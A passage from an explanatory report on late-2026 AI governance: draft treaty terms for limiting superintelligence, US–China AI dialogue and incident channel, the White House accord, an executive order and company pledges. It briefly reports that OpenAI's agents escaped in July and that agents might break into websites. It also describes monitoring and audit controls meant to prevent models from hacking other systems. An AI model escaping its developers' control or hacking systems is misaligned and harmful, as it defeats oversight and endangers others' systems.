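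Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits hold for a fixed period and the signatories set up a new organisation at the start to work out the conditions for relaxing them. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances if it gave four months' notice, one month more than the NPT requires. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre, so signatories could respond in time if a country outside the treaty started building one.

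For other countries, the notice period for leaving the agreement looks too short. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the chips would still exist, so a state that left could start a banned training run as soon as its notice ended. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might have little time to stop the run.

The NPT also began with a fixed term of 25 years. When its members made it permanent in 1995, the states without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of pressing the five nuclear powers to disarm. If an AI treaty similarly allowed some states what it denied to others, its signatories might do better to renew it for limited periods.

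Scher and colleagues would wait for stronger evidence. Their possible conditions include a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), an expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They expect this could take decades. Finke's plan leaves the hardest question to an organisation that doesn't exist yet. That may be sensible, because nobody can now say what evidence would show that superintelligence was safe to build.

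### What governments and companies have promised

By early December 2026, governments and companies had agreed to much less than any of these proposals call for. In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

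The incident channel addresses accidents like the one in July. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger would be an agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. But each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which to share. Companies can also be slow to notice an incident, as OpenAI was in July.

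On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment and ensure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will check these controls and report to a committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

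On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A federal "Super Intelligence Force" is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in early February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

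In June, Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the review as voluntary.

Some company leaders say they want to go more slowly. In a September essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. But admitting evaluators was the only one of the three steps that Anthropic committed to on its own,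 and it slows development only if a company acts on what the evaluators find. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat.

| Commitment | Stage it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| American export controls | Obtaining chips | The US government, under binding law |
| White House accord | Training, running models inside the company, and release | Auditors whom each company chooses |
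| Anthropic's and OpenAI's promise on evaluators | Potentially every stage inside the company | Outside evaluators |
| June executive order | The month before release | US agencies, if the company agrees |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Military use | Nobody so far |
| US–China incident channel | The aftermath of an accident or attack | Each government reports on itself |

The accord covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. But no commitment in the table caps a model's capabilities or forbids a company to publish a model's weights. The only binding measure limits China's access to chips and doesn't restrict what American companies may train.

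A binding international limit looks unlikely while Trump is president. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to be careful". Some members of Congress want much stronger limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, responded to Wang's essay by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that it "can't wait until 2027".
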